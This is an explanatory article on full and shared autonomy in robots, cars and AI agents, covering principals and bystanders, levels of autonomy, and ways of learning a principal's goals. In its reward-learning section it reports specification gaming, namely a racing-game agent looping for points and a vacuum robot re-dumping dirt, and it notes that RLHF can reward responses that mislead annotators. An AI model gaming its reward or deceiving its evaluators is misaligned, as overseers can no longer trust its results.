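# Full autonomy and shared autonomy: how systems take goals from some people and deal with others

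## What are full autonomy and shared autonomy, and which people are involved?

A fully autonomous system receives a goal from a person and then chooses and executes every action itself. Under shared autonomy, which many engineers call "shared control", a person stays at the controls during the task, and the person's input and the system's choices together determine what happens. Both arrangements began in robotics and are now also used in cars and in AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. In all of these, someone sets the goal, someone may help control the system as it runs, and there are usually other people whom its actions could affect.

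A self-driving car operates with full autonomy when a passenger only names a destination and the software chooses the lane, the speed and when to brake. The same car operates with shared autonomy when only its driver assistance is running. A driver then chooses the destination and holds the wheel while the software nudges the steering back toward the middle of the lane, so both determine the car's path. A driver in the next lane may not know which mode the car is in.

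Another arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person issues high-level commands, watches, and steps in when needed. In the car, the person would tell the software to take the next exit, let it steer, and watch the road. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, compare this to managing a member of staff, where the manager gives directives and receives summaries. One of their examples is the Mars rover. Signals take several minutes to arrive, so operators on Earth can't steer it around rocks in real time. Instead, they specify where a movement should end, and the rover uses its own sensors to get there.

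Supervisory control and full autonomy differ in how long a person can leave the system unattended. *Autonomy*, a survey text on human-robot interaction, uses this time as a working measure for mobile robots: the longer people can neglect a robot, the higher its level of autonomy. This measure is cruder than the numbered levels of automation that engineers often quote, but people can take it with a watch.

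A claim of full autonomy also needs to specify the conditions it covers. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) ties autonomy to specific operating contexts, and in *A topology of shared control systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) call it a myth that robots can be fully autonomous always and everywhere. They accept full automation where engineers can predict the environment accurately and failure is tolerable, such as on a conveyor belt. A car that drives itself only in one city and only in fair weather is fully autonomous under those conditions, but it doesn't contradict their claim, which is about autonomy in all places and at all times.

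Their definition of shared control is stricter than the everyday one. Person and robot must act at the same time, within one cycle of sensing and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This sorts the features of an assisted car rather neatly:

- Lane-keeping that applies force to the steering wheel while the driver also holds it counts as shared control.
- A warning beep does not, because it helps the driver to perceive and does none of the driving.
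- Stability control does not count either when it makes corrections that are beyond a human driver, since the driver could never have done that part alone.
- A motorway mode that drives for ten minutes and then gives the wheel back is traded control: person and machine take turns.

### Principal, operator and other people

The principal is the person whose wishes the system should serve. The operator supplies control input while the system runs. Other people encounter the system or are affected by it, but did not set its goal.

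| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who controls the car on the way | Whom the car meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The passenger | The software | Other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Shared autonomy | The driver | The driver and the software together | The same people |
| Supervisory control | The person supervising | The software, with commands and occasional takeovers by the supervisor | The same people |

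The driver of an assisted car is commonly both principal and operator, but the two roles can belong to different people. In a taxi with the same lane-keeping system, the passenger is the principal and the driver is the operator. The roles can be harder to assign in surgery. In 2001, as Niemeyer and colleagues recount, a surgeon in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The surgeon was plainly the operator. The patient never touched a control but has the better claim to be the principal, because the operation was done for the patient's sake.

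Researchers were rather late to consider people other than a robot's users. Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, were already developing a separate way to evaluate robots for the bystander role, but the organisers of the workshop *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020) still had to argue that the field should look beyond users. They proposed the name "incidentally copresent persons" for people who do not seek out a robot but find themselves near one. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of such people, recalls an incident in September 2022, when a delivery robot hesitated at a police line and then drove past the tape into a crime scene, in front of baffled onlookers who were not its customers.

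Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) note that studies of robots in public places describe mostly two kinds of behaviour, helping the robot and obstructing or abusing it, and that some studies follow passers-by as they become users. A role is therefore a relation between a person and a system at a given moment. A passenger who gets out of a car and crosses in front of it becomes one of the other people the system has to deal with. These other people also include some who are not bystanders, such as a driver in the next lane who wants the same stretch of road as the merging car.

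### The interaction as a game with two players

Engineers use a few terms from the theory of decision-making to describe precisely how these roles differ. A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance where each vehicle is and how fast it moves. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as slowing down when the gap ahead gets short. A reward function scores states and actions, and so specifies what the system should pursue. It can give a collision a very low score without specifying how to avoid one, so finding actions that score well is a separate step. The result of that step is the policy.

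Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, starts from the observation that a robot among people is not the only one acting. She writes the state as

$$x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)$$

where $W$ stands for the world, $R$ for the robot and $H$ for the human. The robot takes an action $u_R$, the human takes an action $u_H$, and each side has a reward function of its own:

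$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

Both actions appear in both functions. How well a merge goes for the car depends on whether the other driver brakes, and how well it goes for her depends on whether the car cuts in. Each side cares about the total over a stretch of time, which for the robot is

$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_R)$$

and the human's total has the same form.

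The parameters $\theta$, which can be thought of as weights, contain the hidden information. Suppose that a passenger scores a trip by adding one point per minute and some number of points per hard braking, with lower scores being better. The motorway takes 20 minutes with six hard brakings, and the back road takes 26 minutes with one. A passenger who adds half a point per braking scores the motorway at 23 and the back road at 26.5. One who adds two points scores the motorway at 32 and the back road at 28. The function and the roads are the same for both passengers, but the better route differs, and the car has no sensor that measures how much weight a passenger gives to hard braking.

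What the software can hold is a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the things it cannot observe. Say that it starts at even odds between those two passengers, and the person in the seat asks for the back road. If a passenger who dislikes braking makes that request four times as often as the other kind, the odds move to four to one, and the belief goes from 50% to 80%. Dragan writes the general rule as

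$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(u_H \mid x^0, u_R, \theta_H)$$

The new belief in a set of parameters is proportional to the old belief times the probability of what the person did, given those parameters, the starting state $x^0$ and the robot's actions.

### Why the passenger's reward should match the car's

Dragan distinguishes the roles with the example of a car that has the same objective as its passenger but a different one from the human drivers around it, who have their own destinations to reach.

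The car must be designed so that $\theta_R$ matches the passenger's $\theta_H$, because it exists to carry out the passenger's wishes. If the two differ, the car efficiently does the wrong thing. Such gaps are easy to create because an engineer has to write the reward function beforehand and, as Dragan puts it, people are terrible at specifying what they want. She concludes that a robot should treat the person's actual wishes as the target and stay uncertain about what they are, rather than take its reward function as given.

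This is also a reason to leave the person at the controls. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), which describes a way to combine the actions of a human "pilot" and a software "copilot", identifies the hidden goal as a key limitation of fully autonomous agents. A driver who decides on the way to stop at a bakery can turn the wheel without explaining her decision to anyone.

The driver in the next lane did not give the car its task, and her reward function need not match the car's. Assuming that the two match would be dangerous, because the car's software would predict that she will brake whenever braking produces the best joint result, and she might not intend to. Copying her reward function into the car would create a different problem, because the car would then serve her at the expense of its passenger.

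The car must still take other people into account, even though its goals need not match theirs. A designer can add heavy penalties to the car's reward function for collisions or for forcing someone else to brake hard, and most passengers would want both. But if an impatient passenger doesn't, a car that copies that passenger's preferences faithfully will drive aggressively, even though its goals match its principal's perfectly. How much weight other people deserve therefore has to be decided on some basis other than the passenger's preferences.

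Dragan's game also has only one human, and the role of $u_H$ depends on who that human is. A passenger in the self-driving car hardly acts after naming the destination, so the difficulty is estimating $\theta_H$. If the human is another driver, the software has to predict $u_H$, which moves a separate vehicle. If the human is the driver of the assisted car, $u_H$ and $u_R$ both control the same steering wheel, and the designer needs an arbitration rule, which decides how the two combine. There is still other traffic around the assisted car, so a complete description needs at least a third player.

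Dragan gives several reasons why assuming that people play the game rationally fails to predict what they do. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, which are pairs of plans that neither side can improve on by changing its own plan alone. At a merge, "the car goes and the driver yields" may be one equilibrium and "the driver goes and the car yields" another, and the mathematics does not determine which one the driver has in mind. People also do not make everyday decisions this way. Practical methods for modelling other drivers therefore all simplify the game somewhere.

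### Where the terms come from

Engineers were sharing control with machines long before Dragan modeled the interaction as a game. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025) reviews a field that goes back more than 40 years and whose vocabulary grew out of the problem of delay. An operator cannot steer a distant robot arm by eye if they see it move only seconds after the command. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for such settings, in which the person issues goals and a lower-level routine on the machine carries them out.

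Shared control followed in the early 1970s, during work on an autonomous control subsystem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task from them, and took suitable control actions. Engineers at the time classed shared control as a kind of supervisory control, alongside traded control. In 1978, in work on undersea robots quoted by Abbink and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank wrote that the human and computer are active at the same time in shared control but take turns in traded control.

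The term "shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later. One of its earliest examples is ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Signals took six to seven seconds to make the round trip, so the robot used its own sensors to handle fine movements. Hagenow and colleagues present ROTEX as early shared autonomy, but Niemeyer and colleagues treat the programming method it demonstrated as a form of supervisory control. By 1994, three of the four engineers who had described ROTEX were already using "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably.

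Later writers tried to distinguish "shared autonomy" from "shared control". Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used "shared autonomy" only for designs that let a robot adapt its own level of autonomy, and left "shared control" for systems where the human adjusts that level by hand. The distinction is sensible, but it was not widely adopted. The 2025 review, also co-written by Selvaggio, uses the terms interchangeably on the ground that the ideas and the practice overlap. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), on semi-autonomous driving, also mentions both together.

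Because the terms are used loosely, a finding about "shared control" can rest partly on systems in which the person and the machine took turns. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024. Twelve of them use traded control, which Abbink and colleagues would have excluded, and fourteen use supervisory control.

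## Is shared autonomy a step on a scale or a different design problem?

One way to avoid loose terms is to place the arrangements on a numbered scale, from teleoperation, in which a person manually operates a machine from a distance, to full autonomy, with shared autonomy somewhere in between. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe this as a common view among researchers and argue that it misleads designers. If shared autonomy is a step towards full autonomy, engineers can start with a shared system and remove the person as the software improves. But if it is a different design problem, a machine that works well alone may still work badly with a person.

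### What the scales measure

Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels in the same 1978 work on undersea robots in which they distinguished shared from traded control. Later writers usually reprint a shortened version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option, and the person remains free to choose another.
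5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only when its own rules call for it.
10. It decides and acts without any regard to the person.

These levels measure who has authority over a decision and, from level 7 upwards, how much the person learns about it. They don't measure how good the machine is at the task. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that Sheridan's levels assume a capable machine and specify who starts its behaviour, who ends it and who may intervene.

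A machine can also rate differently on different parts of one job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A navigation app gathers traffic data and computes a route without help, but the driver still steers the car. A single rating for the app would have to average a 10 for the first two tasks and a 1 for the steering. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the ten-point scale to the decision and action functions.

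The engineering association SAE International publishes a six-level scale for cars called J3016. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 it drives by itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver as a fallback under its specified conditions, and a Level 5 car is not limited to such conditions. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes this as a scale of driver disinvolvement, meaning how little the driver has to do.

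Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the role that remains for the user, who is whoever made the request (a human or another AI agent). Their example keeps the model, the tools and the request constant. A user asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes:

- **Operator (Level 1).** The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request.
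- **Collaborator (Level 2).** Both work in parallel from a plan that the user can edit, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work.
- **Consultant (Level 3).** The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's preferences. The user can comment or pause the agent but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (Level 4).** The agent contacts the user only about obstacles that it can't resolve, such as a login page, or to get consent for a consequential action.
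- **Observer (Level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and his co-authors use "operator" more narrowly than usual, because their "collaborator" also supplies control input while the agent runs. At each higher level, developers design the agent to run with less user involvement. They treat autonomy as separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while one that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) similarly lists autonomy as one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less agent-like.

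### Objections to a single scale

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense (DoD), rejects levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded. The co-chairs concluded that the studies were of little help to designers and even "counter-productive", because they focused on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also objected that levels wrongly imply that a class of vehicles can operate at one level for an entire mission. A drone may fly to an area by itself and then need close human direction there.

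The task force thought the military was using too little autonomy. It proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a framework in which designers assign each cognitive function to the human or the computer, and the assignment can vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command. This is a serious objection to rating a vehicle's autonomy with a single number, but a weaker one to the scheme of Parasuraman and his colleagues, which already separates functions.

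Johnson and colleagues go further, arguing that even adjustable autonomy, which lets a system move up and down the scale during a task, has the wrong focus because designers still ask only who should have control at each moment. Their approach, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning that what one party does depends on what the other does. In a comparison they borrow from music, a pianist may read the same notes in a solo as in a duet, but the duet also requires listening and adjusting. Similarly, a robot can be fully self-sufficient and still lack abilities it needs to work with a person. It can use a person's advice on navigation only if its navigation program accepts outside guidance, and it must be able to report its status if the person needs to know how it is doing.

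That undermines plans to build a shared system and gradually remove the person, or to add a person to a finished autonomous system. The paper argues from examples rather than from an experiment, but the point about navigation doesn't need one, because an interface for advice is a separate piece of engineering.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on user interfaces, argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, can set focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment.

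Kim and colleagues criticise the same assumption in robotics, where many models imply that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. They use two axes, which differ from Shneiderman's. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a robot works without a human operator, and intentional autonomy is the degree to which it pursues a goal that it represents internally. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm both need a lot of human involvement, but the swarm also does a lot of goal-directed work itself. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator and pursues no goal, so it scores high on operational autonomy and low on intentional autonomy.

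On this map, shared autonomy is the region where human and robot are both intentionally involved. The taxonomy's remaining forms are non-deterministic autonomy (how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified before it started), cognitive autonomy and physical autonomy.

The taxonomy came out of a review of 500 papers on human-robot interaction. Only 235 defined robot autonomy or implied a definition, and 178 of those used the operational sense. Mixing these senses may explain some contradictory results. One study in the review found that more autonomy increased trust in a robot and another found that it reduced trust, but the first seems to have varied human intervention and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. The taxonomy still partly relies on the single scale, though. It rates shared autonomy by the balance between human and robot, counting it as "high" when they are about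 equally involved, so a pair that both do very little could score as high as a pair that both do a lot.

### What defenders of levels reply

One reply is that levels were only ever meant to describe the relationship between person and machine, and that engineers can measure capability separately. Goodrich and colleagues propose such a measure. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, which they call its behaviour potential $BP(R)$, and the subset that reaches a goal state, which is its success potential $SP(R)$. The ratio of the two is the robot's fulfilment:

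$$\text{fulfilment} = \frac{|SP(R)|}{|BP(R)|}$$

If a delivery robot's program can produce 200 courses of events and 150 of them end at the right door, its fulfilment is 0.75, and it would need help in the other 50. A thermostat that only has to cool a room can have a fulfilment of 1 even though it does very little, so the size of the success potential matters too. Engineers can use these measures to rank programs into levels of capability, alongside Sheridan's levels. But ranking how well a robot does alone doesn't measure how well it would do with a partner. Goodrich and colleagues recognise this by defining separate algorithms for interaction.

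Levels have also helped designers consider options between manual control and full automation. Engineers used to assign each task either to the human or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Intermediate levels let them keep operators involved, with the aim of preserving their awareness of the situation. The scale also gave researchers a variable for experiments, and those who study human-robot interaction manipulate operational autonomy more often than other forms of autonomy.

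Levels are also useful for regulation, because a rule needs a boundary that people can check. California, for example, uses the SAE levels to define which vehicles its rules for autonomous cars cover. Feng and colleagues propose a similar use of levels for AI agents, called "autonomy certificates". A third party would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

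Testers would find an agent's autonomy level by first running it without a user. If it failed to reach a set score, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. This test is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent designed to run alone but bad at its task would fail the early rounds and receive a lower level, even though its design hadn't changed.

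Some researchers use a coarse scale but don't rely on it alone. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medical care, calls for reports on what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without input, and who sets goals and stays accountable. It also sorts systems into low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. This seems the most defensible use of levels. A regulator can learn from a level whether a driver may sleep, but the level doesn't specify how an engineer should combine the driver's steering with the software's.

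Moving up the levels of driving automation can replace one design problem with another. Lane-keeping that applies force while the driver holds the wheel is a Level 1 feature, and it is also shared control in the strict sense used by Abbink and his co-authors. A Level 3 car that drives for a while and then returns the wheel to the driver uses traded control. Engineers who move from the first design to the second no longer need to combine two steering inputs, but they do need to make the handover safe.

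### Specifying the goal before or during the task

Under full autonomy, the principal specifies the goal before the system acts, but under shared autonomy the principal keeps specifying it while the system acts, and does much of this through the controls.

The terms from Dragan's game make the contrast precise. A fully autonomous car has an estimate $\hat\theta$ of what its passenger wants and applies a policy $\pi$ to each state $x^t$:

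$$a^t = \pi(x^t; \hat\theta)$$

Here $a^t$ is what actually happens to the steering and the brakes at time $t$. The passenger's influence on it runs entirely through $\hat\theta$. In a car with shared autonomy, the driver's input $u_H^t$ has two effects:

$$a^t = f(u_H^t, u_R^t) \qquad b^{t+1}(\theta_H) \propto b^t(\theta_H)\, P(u_H^t \mid x^t, \theta_H)$$

The function $f$ is the arbitration rule, $u_R^t$ is the software's input, and the other formula is a belief update like Dragan's. The same $u_H^t$ appears in both formulas.

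Suppose the assisted car is approaching a motorway exit on the right, and the driver turns the wheel slightly to the right. Her turn moves the car, but it is also evidence that she wants the exit, in which case the software should stop nudging the car back to the middle of the lane. But she may only be avoiding a pothole, in which case she would welcome the nudge a second later. The software has to respond before it can be sure which is true, and its response changes what she does next. If it resists, she may push harder, and a hard push against resistance means something different from a hard push on a free wheel. Methods of goal inference have to deal with this ambiguity.

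A passenger who names a destination tells the car where to go but doesn't also steer it, so a mistake in the estimated goal $\hat\theta$ can last for the whole trip.

A person can specify a goal beforehand without specifying the actions. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot whose programmer wrote "forward 1m, turn left" with one that is given only a destination and finds its own path. Neither robot needs an operator along the way. Full and shared autonomy differ in what the principal still has to decide once the task is running. A passenger who changes the destination halfway through is briefly specifying the goal again.

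The same point applies outside driving, to the AI agent that researches generative AI. The user's request doesn't specify which literature matters or what form the report should take, so at Level 5 the agent has to decide both from the request alone. At Level 3 the user can read the plan and ask the agent to leave out the data analysis until she has seen the research questions. Her comment redirects the work and gives the agent some information about what she wants. At Level 4 the agent picks a format, bullet points with key takeaways, and asks her to confirm it. If she says no, the agent drops the bullet points but learns very little about what she would prefer.

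### Proposing, evaluating and executing an action

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) explicitly models the human response as part of the system. One party proposes an action, another evaluates it, and the result determines which action the system executes. How a proposal is resolved depends on how authority is currently divided and how attentive the person is.

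| Arrangement | Who proposes or selects the action | Evaluation | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person | None | The person |
| Full autonomy | The robot | None | The robot |
| Advice | The robot | The person accepts or rejects | The person in both cases |
| Approval | The robot | The person accepts or rejects | The robot after a yes, the person after a no |

There is also a recovery mode with a fallback policy, for when the interaction breaks down, for example because the person isn't paying attention. For advice and approval, the rule is

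$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_c & \text{with probability } \rho(s, a_c) \\ a' \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the person accepts the proposal in state $s$, and $\pi_H$ is the policy that the person would follow alone. Teleoperation and full autonomy skip the evaluation, and the selected action simply happens. They also correspond to the limits of approval: if the person accepts everything, the robot's choices all go through, and if the person rejects everything, the person does all the choosing.

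A designer can't set $\rho$ like a level on a scale, because $\rho$ depends on what the robot proposes, where it proposes it and how attentive the person is.

The paper's example is a choice among three bridges. Each has an immediate reward, which can differ for person and robot, and a later payoff that arrives with some probability:

| Bridge | Immediate reward for the person | Immediate reward for the robot | Later payoff | Probability |
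|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B2 | −15 | −40 | 150 | 0.99 |
| B3 | −15 | 20 | 112 | 0.9 |

The person is short-sighted and multiplies later payoffs by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. Under teleoperation the person picks B1, which is worth $15 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 16.6$ to her, just above B2's 14.7. Under full autonomy the robot picks B3, which is worth $20 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 112 \approx 120$ at its discount factor.

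Now the robot advises B2. If the person accepts, the model counts her immediate reward but the robot's long view of the payoff, which gives $-15 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 150 \approx 132$. If she refuses, she takes B1 and gets 16.6. The expected value of advice is therefore

$$V = 132\rho + 16.6(1 - \rho)$$

With an attentive person who accepts 95% of the time, that comes to about 126, more than under either teleoperation or full autonomy. With an inattentive person who accepts 20% of the time, it is only about 40. Advice does better than full autonomy when $\rho$ is above roughly 0.90.

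That threshold depends heavily on whose rewards count. The figure of 120 for full autonomy uses the robot's immediate reward of 20 for B3, but the 132 for advice uses the person's immediate reward. If the person is the principal, her rewards should count throughout. Using her rewards and applying the long view to every option, B3 is worth about 85, B1 about 23 and B2 still 132, so advice is the better choice once she accepts it about 57% of the time. Shekhar and colleagues present their valuation as illustrative and assume the acceptance rates of 95% and 20% in this example.

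They then ran the model in a simulated grid with three bridges, using a formula in place of the human. At the starting point, acceptance rose only from 50% at very low attention to 56% at very high attention, but giving advice had a higher value than staying silent at every level of attention. Near the second bridge, the robot did best to suggest going left when attention was low or medium, and crossing when it was high. A designer who had fixed the robot's level at "gives advice" would still have to work out which advice suits the person's current state. Because no human took part, the experiment shows only what follows from the assumptions about attention.

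The model also shows that inattention has opposite effects at two adjacent levels of the ten. A level 5 system needs the person's approval to act, while a level 6 system acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If the person is distracted and doesn't respond, the level 5 system does nothing and the level 6 system goes ahead. A designer therefore can't treat the move from 5 to 6 as just a little more autonomy.

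Shekhar and colleagues do not claim that shared autonomy needs new mathematics. An engineer could put the person's acceptance and the robot's movement into one table of probabilities and solve it as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Their model keeps the two separate so that a designer can change the assumptions about the person without rewriting the model of the robot's movement. The case for treating shared autonomy as a different design problem therefore depends on what the designer has to specify, since the planning methods can stay the same.

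The model also covers only half of the structural difference. When the person rejects a proposal, she takes control, but the robot doesn't use the rejection to revise an estimate of what she wants, because the model contains no belief about her goal. She also judges a finished proposal, whereas two parties holding the same steering wheel act at the same time. Abbink and his co-authors would not call advice or approval shared control.

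## How does a fully autonomous system find out what its principal wants?

The most direct way to tell a fully autonomous system what its principal wants is to write the goal as a reward function. But according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a person's true reward function is too complex to codify exactly, so in practice the system optimises a proxy that approximates it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer the true reward from other evidence, including what people do, which options they pick, and which proxy they wrote.

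### How a written goal goes wrong

A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a real case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark documented in 2016. The boat in a racing game was meant to win the race, and game points seemed a reasonable proxy because points and winning usually go together. But the software found a spot on the course where the boat could collect points by looping in place, without winning.

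A person sharing control of the boat could have steered it out of the loop, but a system that runs alone keeps making the same mistake. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

In inverse reinforcement learning, software observes behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. It updates its belief about that function much as in Dragan's formula, so it needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they are noisily rational, so that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

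$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, a; \theta)}$$

Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if $\theta$ describes her wishes. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, so her behaviour carries no information, while at a very high $\beta$ she almost always picks the best action.

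The passenger's back road is six minutes slower than the motorway but has five fewer hard brakings. If she has always driven the back road herself, and she chooses well, then avoiding one hard braking must be worth more than 1.2 minutes to her. The software can't tell from this whether the figure is 1.3 or 13 minutes, because she would take the back road either way. To narrow it down, the software needs to see what she chooses on other trips with different trade-offs.

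Software can also learn from comparisons, by showing a person two options and asking which is better. The usual model makes her answer depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

She picks A about 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and about 95% of the time if it is better by three. Comparisons also let people judge things they couldn't do themselves, so a passenger who has never learned to drive can still choose between two rides.

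Developers train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare a language model's responses, software fits a reward function to their choices, and further training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses of this method. Annotators sometimes prefer a response because it has misled them, which rewards deception. And because they judge one response at a time, the model gets little reward for asking a question that would help several messages later.

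### Reading the written goal as evidence

Inverse reward design keeps the written reward function but treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind. After deployment the robot comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't cover. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

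The inference starts from how Alice would have chosen her function. She tested it in an environment without lava, called $\tilde M$, and she presumably picked weights $\tilde w$ that made the robot behave well there. So the probability of her writing $\tilde w$, if $w^*$ are the weights she really cares about, is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

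The vector $\phi(\xi)$ describes a route $\xi$, for instance by counting its grass cells and dirt cells. The expectation is the true value of the routes that a robot would take in the test environment if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

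Alice's test environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same routes there. What she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. The robot is much less uncertain about grass, because the test environment had grass.

The robot still has to plan with this belief, and planning for the average reward function would ignore its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible weights from its belief and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked considerably better than taking one worst case for the whole route.

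"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor and observed only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both kinds did worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake a lava cell for the target.

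No real designer wrote a reward function for this experiment, so it doesn't test whether people's mistakes look like Alice's. The paper also points out that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with unfamiliar bad ones. It suggests that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer a follow-up question.

### Assistance games

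Asking questions only makes sense if the system's model includes somebody who can answer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the person as a second player who also wants the system to succeed. They define the game, now usually known as an assistance game, as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the world.
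- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and the parameters.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

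At the start, the human learns $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. In every round, both observe the state and act, and each sees what the other did. Dragan's two-player game gave each side its own reward function, but here both share the human's. This keeps the robot from copying a person's wants as goals for itself. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without acquiring a goal of having coffee itself.

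The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$. She first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she just does what is best in her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as expert behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, plans for the middle of that range, and makes 90 staples, for a total of about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in her own turn, but the robot can read it as a sign that she cares about both and make 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. At the best equilibrium she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly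 0.45 to 0.55.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person demonstrating a task acts as if she were alone, and so won't choose her actions to teach the robot. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared demonstrations that software had chosen for teaching with demonstrations that simply maximised reward, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned more from the teaching demonstrations on all three measures. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to teach, and so to break the assumption behind many learning methods.

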